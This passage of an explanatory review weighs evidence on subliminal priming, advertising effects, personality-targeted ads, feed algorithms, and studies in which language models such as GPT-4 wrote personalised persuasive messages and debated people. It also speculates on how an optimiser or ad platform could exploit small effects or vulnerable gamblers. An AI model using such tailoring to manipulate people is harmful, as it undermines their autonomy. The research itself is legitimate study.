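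Journals have made this problem worse by tending to publish significant results and reject the rest. This selection has damaged research on priming in general, most of which uses words or images that people can see. In a 1996 experiment, students who had worked with words associated with old age walked away more slowly. Scientific American's *What's Next for Psychology's Embattled Field of Social Priming* recalls that in 2011 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote of such findings that "disbelief is not an option". A prominent replication failed the next year. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) calculates that the 15 tests published by then were compatible with a new study finding anything from a very large effect to a slight one in the wrong direction.

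In *Priming Behavior* (2023), Dai and colleagues combined 351 studies, found an average standardised effect of 0.37 and concluded that priming is real. But 84 per cent of the effects came from visible primes, so even if the average is sound, it reveals little about messages that people cannot see. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) replies that the average effect was only about 0.02 in preregistered studies, whose authors had committed to a hypothesis and method in advance. Only three of the 224 reports were preregistered, so that figure is uncertain too.

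### Subliminal messages and liking

The experiments with drinks measured choices. Research on *evaluative conditioning* comes closer to measuring preferences. People see a neutral item, such as an unfamiliar brand of water, together with something they already like, such as puppies, and may come to like the brand too. The method works when people can see both items. *Contingency Awareness in Evaluative Conditioning* (Heycke, 2018) cites a meta-analysis of 253 studies with an average standardised effect of 0.52.

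Heycke and his colleagues tested whether conditioning still works when people cannot see the neutral item. They repeated earlier studies that had reported subliminal conditioning, and registered some of their plans in advance. They also tried changes that might have strengthened the effect, such as presenting the paired items at the same moment or asking people to choose between items instead of rating them. When the images really were subliminal, people's liking did not change. Heycke suspects that the earlier studies had worked because some participants could see the flashes.

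Elgendi and colleagues take a more favourable view. They describe it as well established that people come to like an image after repeated subliminal exposure, even when it isn't paired with something pleasant, such as puppies. Such a change in liking would count as a preference shift only if it outlasted the session, and the same doubts about visibility apply.

### What an optimiser could exploit

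On the most favourable reading of the evidence, a subliminal message can sometimes influence which of several similar products someone chooses, if they already want one, and the effect lasts less than 15 minutes. It may well have no effect. None of the experiments found that a subliminal message gave anyone a lasting new preference.

Even so, a system that learned from millions of users could overcome some of the limits that made subliminal cinema advertising fail. It could detect an effect far too small for a psychologist to find. The effect would also not need to last, because a food-delivery app could flash a brand seconds before a hungry customer ordered lunch.

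Bustin and colleagues suggest that messages could also be matched to personality, because the Red Bull flashes affected only people who scored high for seeking thrills. That result came from 140 people and only just reached statistical significance. If some people are much more susceptible than others, an average near zero could hide strong effects on a few. *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing* tested this by reanalysing 26 null results from eight studies, and found that differences between people were not hiding effects.

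Messages below awareness are also hard to deliver in practice. A phone screen that refreshes 60 times a second cannot show an image for less than about 17 milliseconds, and some people can see flashes that short. A ranked feed selects whole posts and videos, so it could not insert flashes unless its engineers added that ability. A system that generates its own video might be able to.

Visible messages work better than subliminal ones, which is the strongest reason to doubt that an optimiser would use subliminal messages. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of visual cues and primes* (2025) found that visual cues can change what people eat, and conditioning works when people see the images. People can also notice a picture without realising that it has influenced them, which is enough to count as manipulation on the hidden-influence account.

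## How much does mass advertising change sales and tastes?

Businesses spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on advertising, nearly all of it visible. Most probably don't know how much it affects their sales, because it is very hard to separate the sales an advertisement causes from those that would have happened anyway.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Companies advertise toys before Christmas and lawnmowers in spring, and online they pay to reach people who already look likely to buy. Comparing people who saw an advertisement with people who didn't can therefore greatly overstate its effect, as Lewis and Rao (2013) show in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*. Suppose an advertisement costs half a cent to show, and each extra customer brings in $30 of profit. It pays for itself if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If viewers of an advertisement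 with that effect were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than non-viewers, the comparison would show a gap about 600 times as large as the true effect, and even a one-point difference would make the gap about 60 times as large.

A randomised experiment solves this problem, but its result may still be too noisy to use. Lewis and Rao analysed 25 online experiments with large American retailers and financial firms. In a typical retail campaign, the advertisements cost 14 cents per person. During the study, people spent $7 each with the retailer on average, with a standard deviation of $75, because most bought nothing and a few spent a lot. If half of each sale is gross profit, the campaign has to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25 per cent return. An experiment with a million people in each group would usually detect that increase, but one with 100,000 in each would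 miss it about three times in four.

In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return on a campaign is more than 100 percentage points wide. A firm that estimated it had broken even could not rule out having lost half its money. Yet an extra 35 cents would raise the average person's spending by 5 per cent, an increase most retailers would welcome. An advertisement can therefore be well worth buying even if its effect is very hard to detect in the data.

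### Television commercials for 288 brands

An *advertising elasticity* is the percentage change in sales that follows a 1 per cent change in advertising. Reviews of published studies used to put the average above 0.15, but this may have been too high, because companies and journals may have had little interest in publicising campaigns that had no effect. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) avoided this bias by applying one method to 288 large American brands of groceries and other packaged goods and reporting every result.

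They combined weekly sales in 12,671 stores from 2010 to 2014 with records of how many households in each local television market saw each brand's commercials. They assumed that the effect of a commercial fades by 10 per cent a week for up to a year, so they measured a brand's advertising in week t as a running total:

Aₜ = aₜ + 0.9aₜ₋₁ + 0.81aₜ₋₂ + …

where aₜ is the advertising shown that week. They then estimated β in the equation

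log(sales) = β log(1 + A) + controls

in which β is very close to the long-run elasticity. The controls removed each store's usual level of sales, the season, national changes from month to month, and the effects of prices and rival advertising. Much of the remaining variation in advertising was accidental. Companies buy as much as 80 per cent of television time well in advance, and stations sell leftover slots in bundles, so a brand may advertise more in Denver than in Dallas one week for reasons unrelated to demand. As a check, the researchers compared stores in counties on either side of the boundaries between television markets, and got nearly the same results.

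The median elasticity was 0.030 without controls for place and time and 0.014 with them, so about half of the apparent effect came from companies advertising where and when people were buying anyway. The table shows how the estimates varied and how much each implies sales would change if a brand permanently doubled its advertising. Doubling multiplies sales by about 2 to the power β, where β is the elasticity.

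| Position among the 288 brands | Elasticity | Change in sales if advertising doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | −0.041 | −2.8% |
| 25th percentile | −0.008 | −0.6% |
| Median | 0.014 | +1.0% |
| 75th percentile | 0.043 | +3.0% |
| 90th percentile | 0.092 | +6.6% |

Much of the spread in the estimates is statistical noise, and two-thirds of them were indistinguishable from zero. The negative figures therefore do not necessarily mean that commercials drove customers away.

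If a brand with the median yearly sales ($341 million) and the median television budget ($10.5 million) doubles that budget, its sales rise by about $3.3 million. If the manufacturer's margin is 30 per cent of the shop price, the manufacturer earns about $1 million more and spends $10.5 million more. The elasticity would have to be about 0.14, ten times the median, for the extra advertising to break even.

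Few companies consider doubling their advertising, so Shapiro and colleagues also calculated what each brand gained from a typical week of commercials compared with skipping that week. More than 80 per cent of brands lost money on that week's commercials. Whether they would be better off with no television advertising is less certain. The researchers estimate that about a third of brands gain from their advertising as a whole, but they could not tell from the data whether more than half of brands gain or lose. They suspect that companies overspend partly because managers' careers would suffer if their campaigns turned out not to work.

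These were all established brands. In the 1980s, researchers could send different commercials to different homes on the same cable network. In 1995, Leonard Lodish and his colleagues combined the results of hundreds of these experiments and found an average elasticity of 0.05 for established products and 0.26 for new ones. That fits the view that advertising mainly informs people.

### eBay's search advertisements

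Search advertising can bring a company almost no extra visits, even though it reaches people who are already looking for something and so ought to sell more than a television commercial does. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports that when eBay stopped paying Microsoft and Yahoo in 2012 for advertisements shown in searches for the word "eBay", about 99.5 per cent of the lost clicks came back through the unpaid link to the same site.

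The researchers then turned off eBay's Google advertisements for other searches, such as "used guitar", in a randomly chosen set of American cities and their surroundings. Sales there hardly fell. A simple comparison of spending and sales had suggested a return of more than 4,000 per cent, but the experiment showed a loss of about 63 cents on every dollar spent. The advertisements attracted people who had never used eBay or seldom bought anything there, but most of the money went on clicks from regular customers who would have come anyway. A little-known shop might get much better results.

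### People who move and keep their brands

None of these estimates can detect a taste that advertising built up over decades. If forty years of commercials have made a coffee brand popular in Ohio, that popularity is part of the Ohio stores' usual sales, which Shapiro and colleagues deliberately removed from their estimates.

The cable experiments offer some evidence that advertising's effects can last for years. Lodish and his colleagues followed sales for two years after households stopped receiving extra commercials. Where the extra commercials had raised sales in the first year, sales stayed higher afterwards, and the total gain roughly doubled. The commercials had no delayed effect in the other cases.

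*The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow, 2012) looked much further back by studying Americans who had moved between states. The leading brand of coffee or mayonnaise differs from region to region. Someone who moves sees the same products, prices and commercials as her new neighbours, so if she still buys differently from them, the cause probably lies in her past.

When people moved to another state, their purchases immediately closed about 60 per cent of the gap between a brand's market shares in the old and new states. The rest of the gap took more than 20 years to halve. Suppose a brand has 70 per cent of the market in one state and 30 per cent in another. People who move from the first to the second will on average buy it 46 per cent of the time soon afterwards, and about 38 per cent of the time two decades later. The researchers attribute 40 per cent of the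 regional variation in market shares to such lasting preferences.

These are preference shifts, since they outlast their causes by many years. But the cause could be advertising, the brands people grew up with, or years of buying the same brand, and the study cannot separate these. It does show that habit can preserve a brand's early advantage for a very long time, however the brand gained it. These people came to prefer one brand of coffee or mayonnaise, but they did not acquire a new want for either product.

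### Whether pharmacists buy branded painkillers

A lasting preference for a brand may also rest on a mistake. In 2013 the pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin and $1.99 for 100 of its own-brand tablets, which had the same dose of the same active ingredient. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues asked in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015) whether people who know a lot about medicines also pay extra. They linked households' purchases to a survey of the main shopper's occupation and knowledge of medicines, and compared people of similar income who used the same chain in the same area.

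Pharmacists chose a national brand for 9 per cent of their headache remedies, compared with 26 per cent for the average household. Shoppers who could name the active ingredient in every brand in the survey were 19 percentage points more likely to buy the shop's own version than shoppers who could name none. Expertise mainly affected what people bought within their own field. Chefs bought the shop's own brand for 77 per cent of their salt, sugar and baking soda, compared with 60 per cent for the average shopper. Knowing about painkillers made no difference to which salt people bought.

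If pharmacists want the same things from a painkiller as everyone else, much of the extra that other people pay for brands comes from false beliefs about the pills, not from a taste for the brand. The researchers found tentative signs that the gap between experts and others was wider for heavily advertised health products. But people may get more relief from a pill they trust, so belief in a brand can be partly self-fulfilling.

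For most food and drink, knowledge explained very little of people's choice of brand. Across 241 types of product, being a chef reduced the chance of buying the national brand by only 2 per cent on average. Chefs may think the famous ketchup is better, or they may just like it, as Becker and Murphy's model allows.

Evdokimova's *Information Distortion in Label Design in the Over-the-Counter Drug Market* has since separated beliefs from tastes more directly. Excedrin Extra Strength and Excedrin Migraine have the same formula, but their prices can differ by up to 20 per cent. She showed people three labels at a time and asked which two drugs would relieve pain most similarly. When two had the same formula and the third shared only a symptom label with one of them, people wrongly chose the pair with the same symptom label 42 per cent of the time. Even after she allowed for such mistakes, brand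 loyalty and a liking for particular labels explained part of what people bought. Better information would therefore reduce the premium people pay for brands, but probably not eliminate it.

### Food advertising to children

Children have had less time to form habits, and many experiments have found that food advertising affects what they eat. In 1982 Gerald Gorn and Marvin Goldberg reported a two-week study at a summer camp in Quebec. Children aged five to eight watched half an hour of television a day with commercials for sweets, commercials for fruit, messages about healthy eating, or none of these. Those who saw commercials for sweets chose more sweets and less fruit at snack time. Removing the commercials for sweets increased the choice of fruit as much as advertising fruit did.

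Food advertising can also make children eat more of foods that weren't advertised. In 2009 Jennifer Harris, John Bargh and Kelly Brownell gave children crackers to eat during a cartoon. Children who saw food commercials ate 45 per cent more than those who saw other commercials, although none of the commercials was for crackers. In 2025 Emma Boyland and her colleagues reported that children aged seven to fifteen ate about 130 calories more over a snack and lunch after five minutes of advertisements for unhealthy food. Advertisements that showed only a brand, with no food, had as large an effect. Boyland's earlier review of similar experiments found no average effect on how much adults ate.

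All these studies measured eating or choices soon after the advertisements. In 2007, Thomas Robinson and his colleagues came closer to measuring taste. They gave three- to five-year-olds several foods, each in two identical portions, one in a McDonald's wrapper and one in a plain wrapper. More than half the children said the carrots in the McDonald's wrapper tasted better, and about a quarter preferred those in the plain wrapper. McDonald's did not sell carrots at the time, so the children could not have learned to like them there. But they knew both the restaurants and the advertising, and either could explain the result.

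Quebec has banned commercial advertising to children under 13 since 1980, which provides evidence over a longer period. The ban affected French-speaking families more than English-speaking ones, who often watched channels from outside the province. Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis used this difference, and comparisons with Ontario and childless households, to estimate that the ban made families 13 per cent less likely to buy fast food in a given week. That is a larger effect than most television advertisers achieve by doubling their budgets. However, the researchers could not randomise the ban, and family spending reveals little about what the children would want as adults.

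### Political advertising

Voters in a general election usually know which party they support, and they hear from both sides. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on whether campaigns change which candidate Americans choose, and found an average effect of zero. The paper's nine new experiments had the same result. Most of the experiments tested visits, phone calls or letters, so they are less informative about television and online advertising.

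The effects of successful persuasion may also fade quickly. In 2006 Alan Gerber and his colleagues got Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign to run about $2 million of commercials at randomly chosen times and places. Support for Perry rose sharply where the commercials ran, but most of the gain was gone a week later. By the standard used here, the commercials changed what people told pollsters without changing their preferences.

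The largest test of online political advertising took place before the 2020 US presidential election. For six weeks, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues replaced the political advertisements in some users' feeds with other advertisements (*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, 2026). Among 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, they detected no effect on turnout, political knowledge, hostility between the parties or opinions of the candidates. They could rule out an effect of more than 0.024 standard deviations on how favourably people viewed Donald Trump.

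One reason is that the campaigns were mostly not trying to change anyone's mind. Allcott and colleagues found that the parties showed their advertisements mainly to their own supporters, and that 46 per cent of the presidential advertisements asked for money while 26 per cent tried to persuade. The experiment also covered only the last weeks of an unusually polarised contest. Advertising might have a larger effect earlier in a campaign, or for a little-known candidate.

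Even so, the campaigns may not have wasted their money, because an effect too small for a study of more than 60,000 people to detect could still be worth paying for. According to the Cato Institute's brief on the experiment, the results are compatible with anything up to 30 net votes and $2,208 in contributions per additional $1,000 of advertising. Earlier research had estimated that television advertising gained about six votes per $1,000.

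### Facebook without advertisements

Since 2013, Facebook has kept advertisements out of the main feed for a random 0.5 per cent of its users. These users have never seen advertisements there. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used this group to test whether advertisements make Facebook less pleasant to use.

In 2022 researchers surveyed 53,083 Facebook users in 13 countries, some of whom saw advertisements on the site and some of whom did not. They offered each person a random sum between $5 and $100 to stop using Facebook for a month, and said that some of those who accepted would really be paid. From the answers, they estimated that the median user would want $31.95 to give up Facebook without advertisements and $31.04 to give it up with them. The difference could easily be chance, but the survey would probably have detected a true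 difference of more than about $3.

So most people either don't mind the advertisements much or find enough useful things in them to make up for the annoyance. The second explanation would fit the view that advertising informs people, but the study doesn't show which explanation is right. Five of the seven authors worked for Meta, which owns Facebook, when they did the research. People without advertisements were also somewhat more likely to answer the survey (3.1 per cent did, against 2.4 per cent of people with them), so the two groups may not have been perfectly alike.

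The study also doesn't measure most of what Galbraith worried about. Advertisements may lead someone to spend more on things she would not otherwise have wanted, even if she values Facebook just as highly with them. Testing his view requires a long-term study, which researchers could do by comparing what the same two groups buy and want. However, both groups still see advertisements elsewhere and live among people who see them on Facebook.

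### How small effects can add up

The experiments suggest that advertising often changes a few people's purchases a lot rather than everyone's a little. A 1 per cent rise in sales, for example, could come from one customer in a hundred doubling her purchases. eBay's advertisements influenced newcomers but not regular customers, and food advertising affected children more than adults. Kalla and Broockman describe a similar pattern in politics. Working America, a group linked to trade unions, used early experiments to find voters whom its canvassers could persuade. In one state, this method gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls and intuition.

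Small effects can also accumulate if they last. Suppose that each year a brand's advertising wins over 1 per cent of the households that do not yet prefer it. After one year the difference would be one percentage point, too small for most studies to detect. If nobody ever switches back, 26 per cent of households will prefer the brand after 30 years. If a third of them switch back each year, the share will level off at about 3 per cent. The long-run power of advertising therefore depends at least as much on how long its effects last as on their initial size. People who move between states keep their brand preferences for decades, while Perry's supporters drifted away within days.

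The view that advertising mainly informs people can explain why famous brands gain so little from more commercials, and why new products and new customers respond more. It doesn't easily explain why someone who moves to a new state passes over its favourite coffee for twenty years, though she could try it at any time, or why carrots taste better in a McDonald's wrapper. These cases support the view that experience and marketing can shape tastes, at least among similar products.

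There is much less evidence for Galbraith's larger claim that advertising increases how much people want in total. If commercials for one brand made people want more of that kind of product, rival brands should often benefit. Shapiro and colleagues found that advertising by a brand's main competitor helped some brands and hurt others, and the average effect was close to zero. In 2019, Chloe Michel and colleagues found that life satisfaction in 27 European countries tended to fall after spending on advertising rose, which is consistent with advertising making people discontented with what they have. But companies also choose when to advertise across whole countries, so this comparison has the same weakness as eBay's original estimate of its returns.

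## Does targeting by personal data and personality add much?

If an advertisement influences a few people a lot and most people hardly at all, as eBay's did, the advertiser gains by finding those few. Targeted advertising can mean using data about individuals to choose who sees an advertisement, or to tailor the message to each person. A coffee roaster chooses its audience when it emails only the people most likely to try a dark roast. If it sends sociable customers a picture of a dinner party and shy ones a picture of an armchair, it is tailoring the message. There is much better evidence that choosing the audience works than that tailoring the message does.

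### How purchase data guide delivery

A shoe shop that advertises on Facebook usually sells its shoes on its own website, where Facebook's owner, Meta, can't see the sales unless the shop adds a *pixel*, a few lines of code that report each purchase to Meta. Meta's software uses the reports to train a model that predicts which other users will buy, so the shop doesn't need to know what its customers have in common. The software then spends the shop's budget on the people with the highest predicted chance of buying, and updates the predictions as more sales come in.

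In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024) experimented on more than 70,000 live Facebook and Instagram campaigns for a week in 2021. In each campaign, they used 5 per cent of the audience and budget to seek purchases, as usual, and another 5 per cent to seek clicks, which Meta can observe without a pixel. They withheld the advertisements from a random tenth of users in each part, to separate the customers such advertisements add from those who would have bought anyway.

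The median cost of an extra customer was $38.16 when ads were optimised for purchases. Applying the median loss from optimising for clicks instead would raise that cost by 31 per cent, to $49.93. At those costs, $1,000 of advertising brings in about 26 extra customers with the purchase data and 20 without it. About 90 per cent of campaigns did worse when optimised for clicks, and small advertisers lost the most.

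These figures may understate the value of outside data, because Meta's click predictions also used data from pixels. They also describe one advertiser switching alone, and if every advertiser lost the data at once, auction prices would change too. Two of the four authors worked for Meta at the time.

Wernerfelt and colleagues also looked at purchases six months later and found that the advertisements designed to produce purchases had gained more long-term customers per dollar. The system may have found people whom the products suited, as we would expect if advertising mainly informs people. But the later purchases could also have come from habit or from further advertising to the same people.

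### Advertisements matched to personality

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers used "Likes", the pages and topics that users had publicly endorsed. They had a database linking millions of users' Likes to their scores on a personality questionnaire. Introverts, for example, were more likely to like "Computers" and the science-fiction series *Stargate*, and extraverts to like "Making People Laugh". The researchers could reach mostly introverted or mostly extraverted audiences by selecting people with such Likes.

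In the first experiment, women saw advertisements for a British beauty retailer, some designed for extraverts and others for introverts. The campaign reached 3,129,993 people, of whom 10,346 clicked and 390 bought something. Women were 1.54 times as likely to buy when the advertisement matched their supposed personality as when it was designed for the opposite type. Matching made no difference to clicks.

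In the second experiment, the researchers advertised a crossword app using people's *openness to experience*, the extent to which they prefer novelty to convention. The campaign reached 84,176 people and led to 1,130 clicks and 500 installations. Matching the advertisement to people's openness increased clicks by 38 per cent and installations by 31 per cent. In the third experiment, the researchers promoted a puzzle game to people who liked similar games and tended to be introverted. An advertisement that offered a way to unwind after a hard day led to 15 per cent more installations per person reached than the company's usual promise of "intense action".

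### Comparison with the best single advertisement

The realistic alternative to matching advertisements to personality is to show everyone whichever advertisement works best overall, since no sensible advertiser would deliberately show introverts the one meant for extraverts. The table uses the beauty retailer's results to compare these two approaches, in purchases per million women reached.

| Advertisement | Shown to introverts | Shown to extraverts |
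|---|---|---|
| Designed for introverts | 159 | 114 |
| Designed for extraverts | 81 | 144 |

Suppose the retailer reaches a million women of each type. If it shows each type the matching advertisement, it makes 159 + 144 = 303 sales. That is about 55 per cent more than the 81 + 114 = 195 sales it makes if it gets every match wrong, but only 11 per cent more than the 159 + 114 = 273 it makes if it shows everyone the advertisement for introverts.

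The extra 30 sales all come from extraverts, who bought more often when they saw the advertisement designed for them. If both advertisements worked equally well on extraverts, a gap that large would still appear by chance about one time in ten. For the crossword app, matching had no advantage. People high in openness installed the app slightly more often after seeing the advertisement designed for conventional people (5.4 installations per thousand, against 4.8 after seeing their matched advertisement), so the company would have done at least as well by showing everybody the advertisement for conventional people.

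### Facebook's choice of audience

In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Matz and colleagues had not assigned people to advertisements at random. Matz and colleagues chose the audiences, but Facebook's delivery system selected which members of each audience saw which advertisement, based on who seemed likely to respond. If the system showed the matching advertisements to keener shoppers, sales would be higher even if matching advertisements to personality had no effect. Matz and colleagues had adjusted for age, but the system uses far more information.

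Matz and colleagues replied that the delivery system was very unlikely to have favoured matching advertisements consistently across several studies with different designs. They encouraged other researchers to repeat the work with Facebook's newer tools for A/B tests, which compare two versions of an advertisement.

Those tools had the same problem. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), a team that included Gordon and several Meta employees, examined 181,890 A/B tests in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*. In 22 per cent of their comparisons, the people who saw one version differed from those who saw the other by more than 0.2 standard deviations on some characteristic. In 3,204 tests that compared an advertisement with no advertisement, the design that Wernerfelt and colleagues used, they found differences that large only 0.16 per cent of the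 time. The imbalance seemed to disappear in 20 A/B tests where the advertiser used the same restrictive settings for every version, but advertisers rarely do this.

Burtch and colleagues did not re-examine the 2017 experiments, so Facebook's system may not have distorted them. But a modest difference between the audiences would be enough to produce an 11 per cent advantage.

### Cambridge Analytica

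Matz and colleagues published their experiments a few months before personality targeting became a political scandal. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, said it could predict the personality of every adult in the United States, and the company claimed in its marketing to have 5,000 pieces of data on each of them. In 2018 newspapers revealed that it had obtained data from a personality quiz on Facebook. The quiz had collected information about the people who took it and about their friends, who had not agreed to this. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

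The UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, investigated the company and reported to Parliament in 2020. She found that it had mostly used common, widely available methods, and that the figure of 5,000 was probably an exaggeration. Its models had some success with the people whose data it had used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of its own staff had doubted its public claims. She also found that it had not taken part in the campaign before Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, beyond some early enquiries.

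Denham had already fined Facebook £500,000 for failing to protect users' data. But her office was enforcing data-protection law and did not measure whether any advertisement had changed a vote. Cambridge Analytica's executives told *The New York Times* in 2017 that they never used personality profiling for Trump. The affair is therefore good evidence that a company misused personal data, but it provides almost no evidence about whether tailored messages persuade people.

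### Choosing among tested political messages

Political scientists have since tested tailoring against the best single message. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes an experiment that Ben Tappin and colleagues published in 2023. They first showed more than 23,000 people either basic information or one of many video ads about an immigration bill or a universal basic income. They trained a model on the results to predict which video would work best on each kind of person. They then showed another 5,000 people the video the model chose for them, the video that had done best overall, a random video, or only the basic information.

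Choosing each person's video by a single characteristic, such as political party, was up to 70 per cent more effective than showing everyone the best video. If the best video moved support for a policy by 2 percentage points, videos chosen this way could move it by 3.4. Using more characteristics, up to four, added nothing further. The advantage differed greatly between the two policies and was smaller when the researchers simulated a less common kind of campaign.

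David Rand, one of the researchers, pointed out that this is harder in a real election. A campaign seldom learns whose mind it changed, whereas a shop learns who bought its product and can keep improving its targeting.

### Messages written by language models

Tappin and colleagues had to choose among existing videos, but a language model can write a new message for every reader, which might make tailoring cheaper and more precise. Matz led one of the first tests, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), in which people judged advertisements that ChatGPT had written to suit different personalities. In one study, people gave higher ratings to iPhone advertisements that suited their levels of extraversion and openness. When the advertisement was written for extraverts, people one standard deviation higher in extraversion said they would pay about $33 more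 for the phone. But nobody in that study had to buy a phone, so their answers may not match what they would actually pay.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) measured how 200-word messages written by GPT-4 changed political attitudes on four issues. Some readers got a message tailored to up to nine personal details, such as age, education and party. Others got one tailored to false details, or a general message written without using personal details. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion, compared with a control group.

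| Issue | True details | False details | General message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On NATO, the general message worked better than messages tailored to either true or false personal details. Messages using true details were nearly six times as effective as those using false ones, so a researcher who compared only those two would wrongly conclude that tailoring helped a great deal. Across the four issues, the difference between the tailored and general messages could have been chance, so the experiment does not show that tailoring does harm. Adding more details made no measurable difference.

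Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe, or treated everyone in a group as alike. This may explain why they found no advantage from targeting, although Tappin and colleagues did. Tappin's model selected videos using data on how similar people had responded, which GPT-4 did not have.

Jacob Teeny and Matz objected that GPT-4 had not tailored the messages enough, and that simple demographic details are a poor substitute for psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that age and party strongly affect political attitudes, and that campaigns have this information about voters but seldom know their personalities. They agreed that richer data or a different method might give tailored messages an advantage.

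GPT-4 is now an old model, but later studies have also mostly found little benefit from personalisation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) found that AI-written messages shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but found no evidence that tailored messages did better than a single general one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that personalisation in conversations with newer models added 0.43 percentage points on average and never more than 1.

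### Debates with access to personal details

The most widely reported evidence for personalised AI persuasion comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued a randomly assigned side for about ten minutes, against either another participant or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received data on the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

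When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81 per cent higher than when they debated a human without the details (margin of error 26 to 161 per cent). When GPT-4 did not have the details, the odds were 22 per cent higher than with a human, a difference that could have been chance. Having the details did not detectably help human debaters.

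These figures don't establish that the details made GPT-4 more persuasive, because they don't compare GPT-4 with and without the details. Because of a calculation error, the original paper reported that the difference between the two was statistically significant. The *Author Correction* (September 2026) reports that the odds were 49 per cent higher with the details than without, with a margin of error from −3 to +128 per cent, so the details may have helped a great deal or not at all. The researchers also found very similar patterns of language in GPT-4's arguments with and without the details.

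### Why the findings conflict

Akbulut and colleagues call the findings on personalisation conflicting, and suggest that different definitions explain some of the disagreement. The choice of comparison probably explains more. Many of the favourable studies, including *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), compare a message matched to the recipient with one meant for somebody else. The beauty retailer's results show that this can make the benefit look about five times as large as it would if the matched message were compared with the best general one.

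Researchers also measure different outcomes. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, asked people how persuasive they found each of ten political advertisements. They defend this measure by citing a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated at 0.41 with people's attitudes or intentions. The relationship is real but loose, and someone may well admire an advertisement that suits her personality without changing her mind.

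Even a chatbot with no personal data can respond to what someone says in a conversation. If a man objects to school uniforms because of the cost, the chatbot can answer that point without knowing his age or party. Personal details may therefore add less to a conversation than to a single message such as an email. Months of private conversations would reveal far more about someone than the six details in Salvi's experiment, so targeting based on them might make more difference.

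These experiments matched messages to ordinary characteristics such as sociability, age and party. Calo was more worried about companies that find an individual's weaknesses, and Matz and colleagues gave the example of showing casino advertisements to people with traits linked to problem gambling. Researchers could not ethically test this, but a casino could reach such people without a personality test or a tailored message. If it reported its customers' deposits to an advertising platform, and problem gamblers deposited most often, the platform's delivery system could learn to show the casino's advertisements to similar people, even if nobody intended it.

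## Do feeds ranked for engagement change what users want?

A feed can fill hours of someone's day, far more than the few seconds an advertisement takes. If seeing a lot of carefully chosen material changes people's tastes, feeds should be among the likeliest places to find the effect. In simulations, learning systems changed their users because the programmers had made the simulated users easy to change. Of several large experiments on real platforms, one found that a feed changed political opinions, and others found large changes in what people watched or listened to, but lasting changes in what people want are much harder to establish.

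### Seven weeks on X

X, formerly Twitter, lets people choose between two feeds. The chronological feed shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which is the default, ranks posts by predicted engagement and adds some from accounts they don't follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they asked American users which feed they had been using, randomly assigned each person to one of the two, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85 per cent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

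The researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the other 3,759. The table shows some of the results as percentages of each group.

| | Chronological throughout | Switched algorithm on | Algorithm throughout | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
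| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on made people use X more and moved their opinions to the right. Their answers became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative (margin of error 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current news. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party. The shift to the right seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

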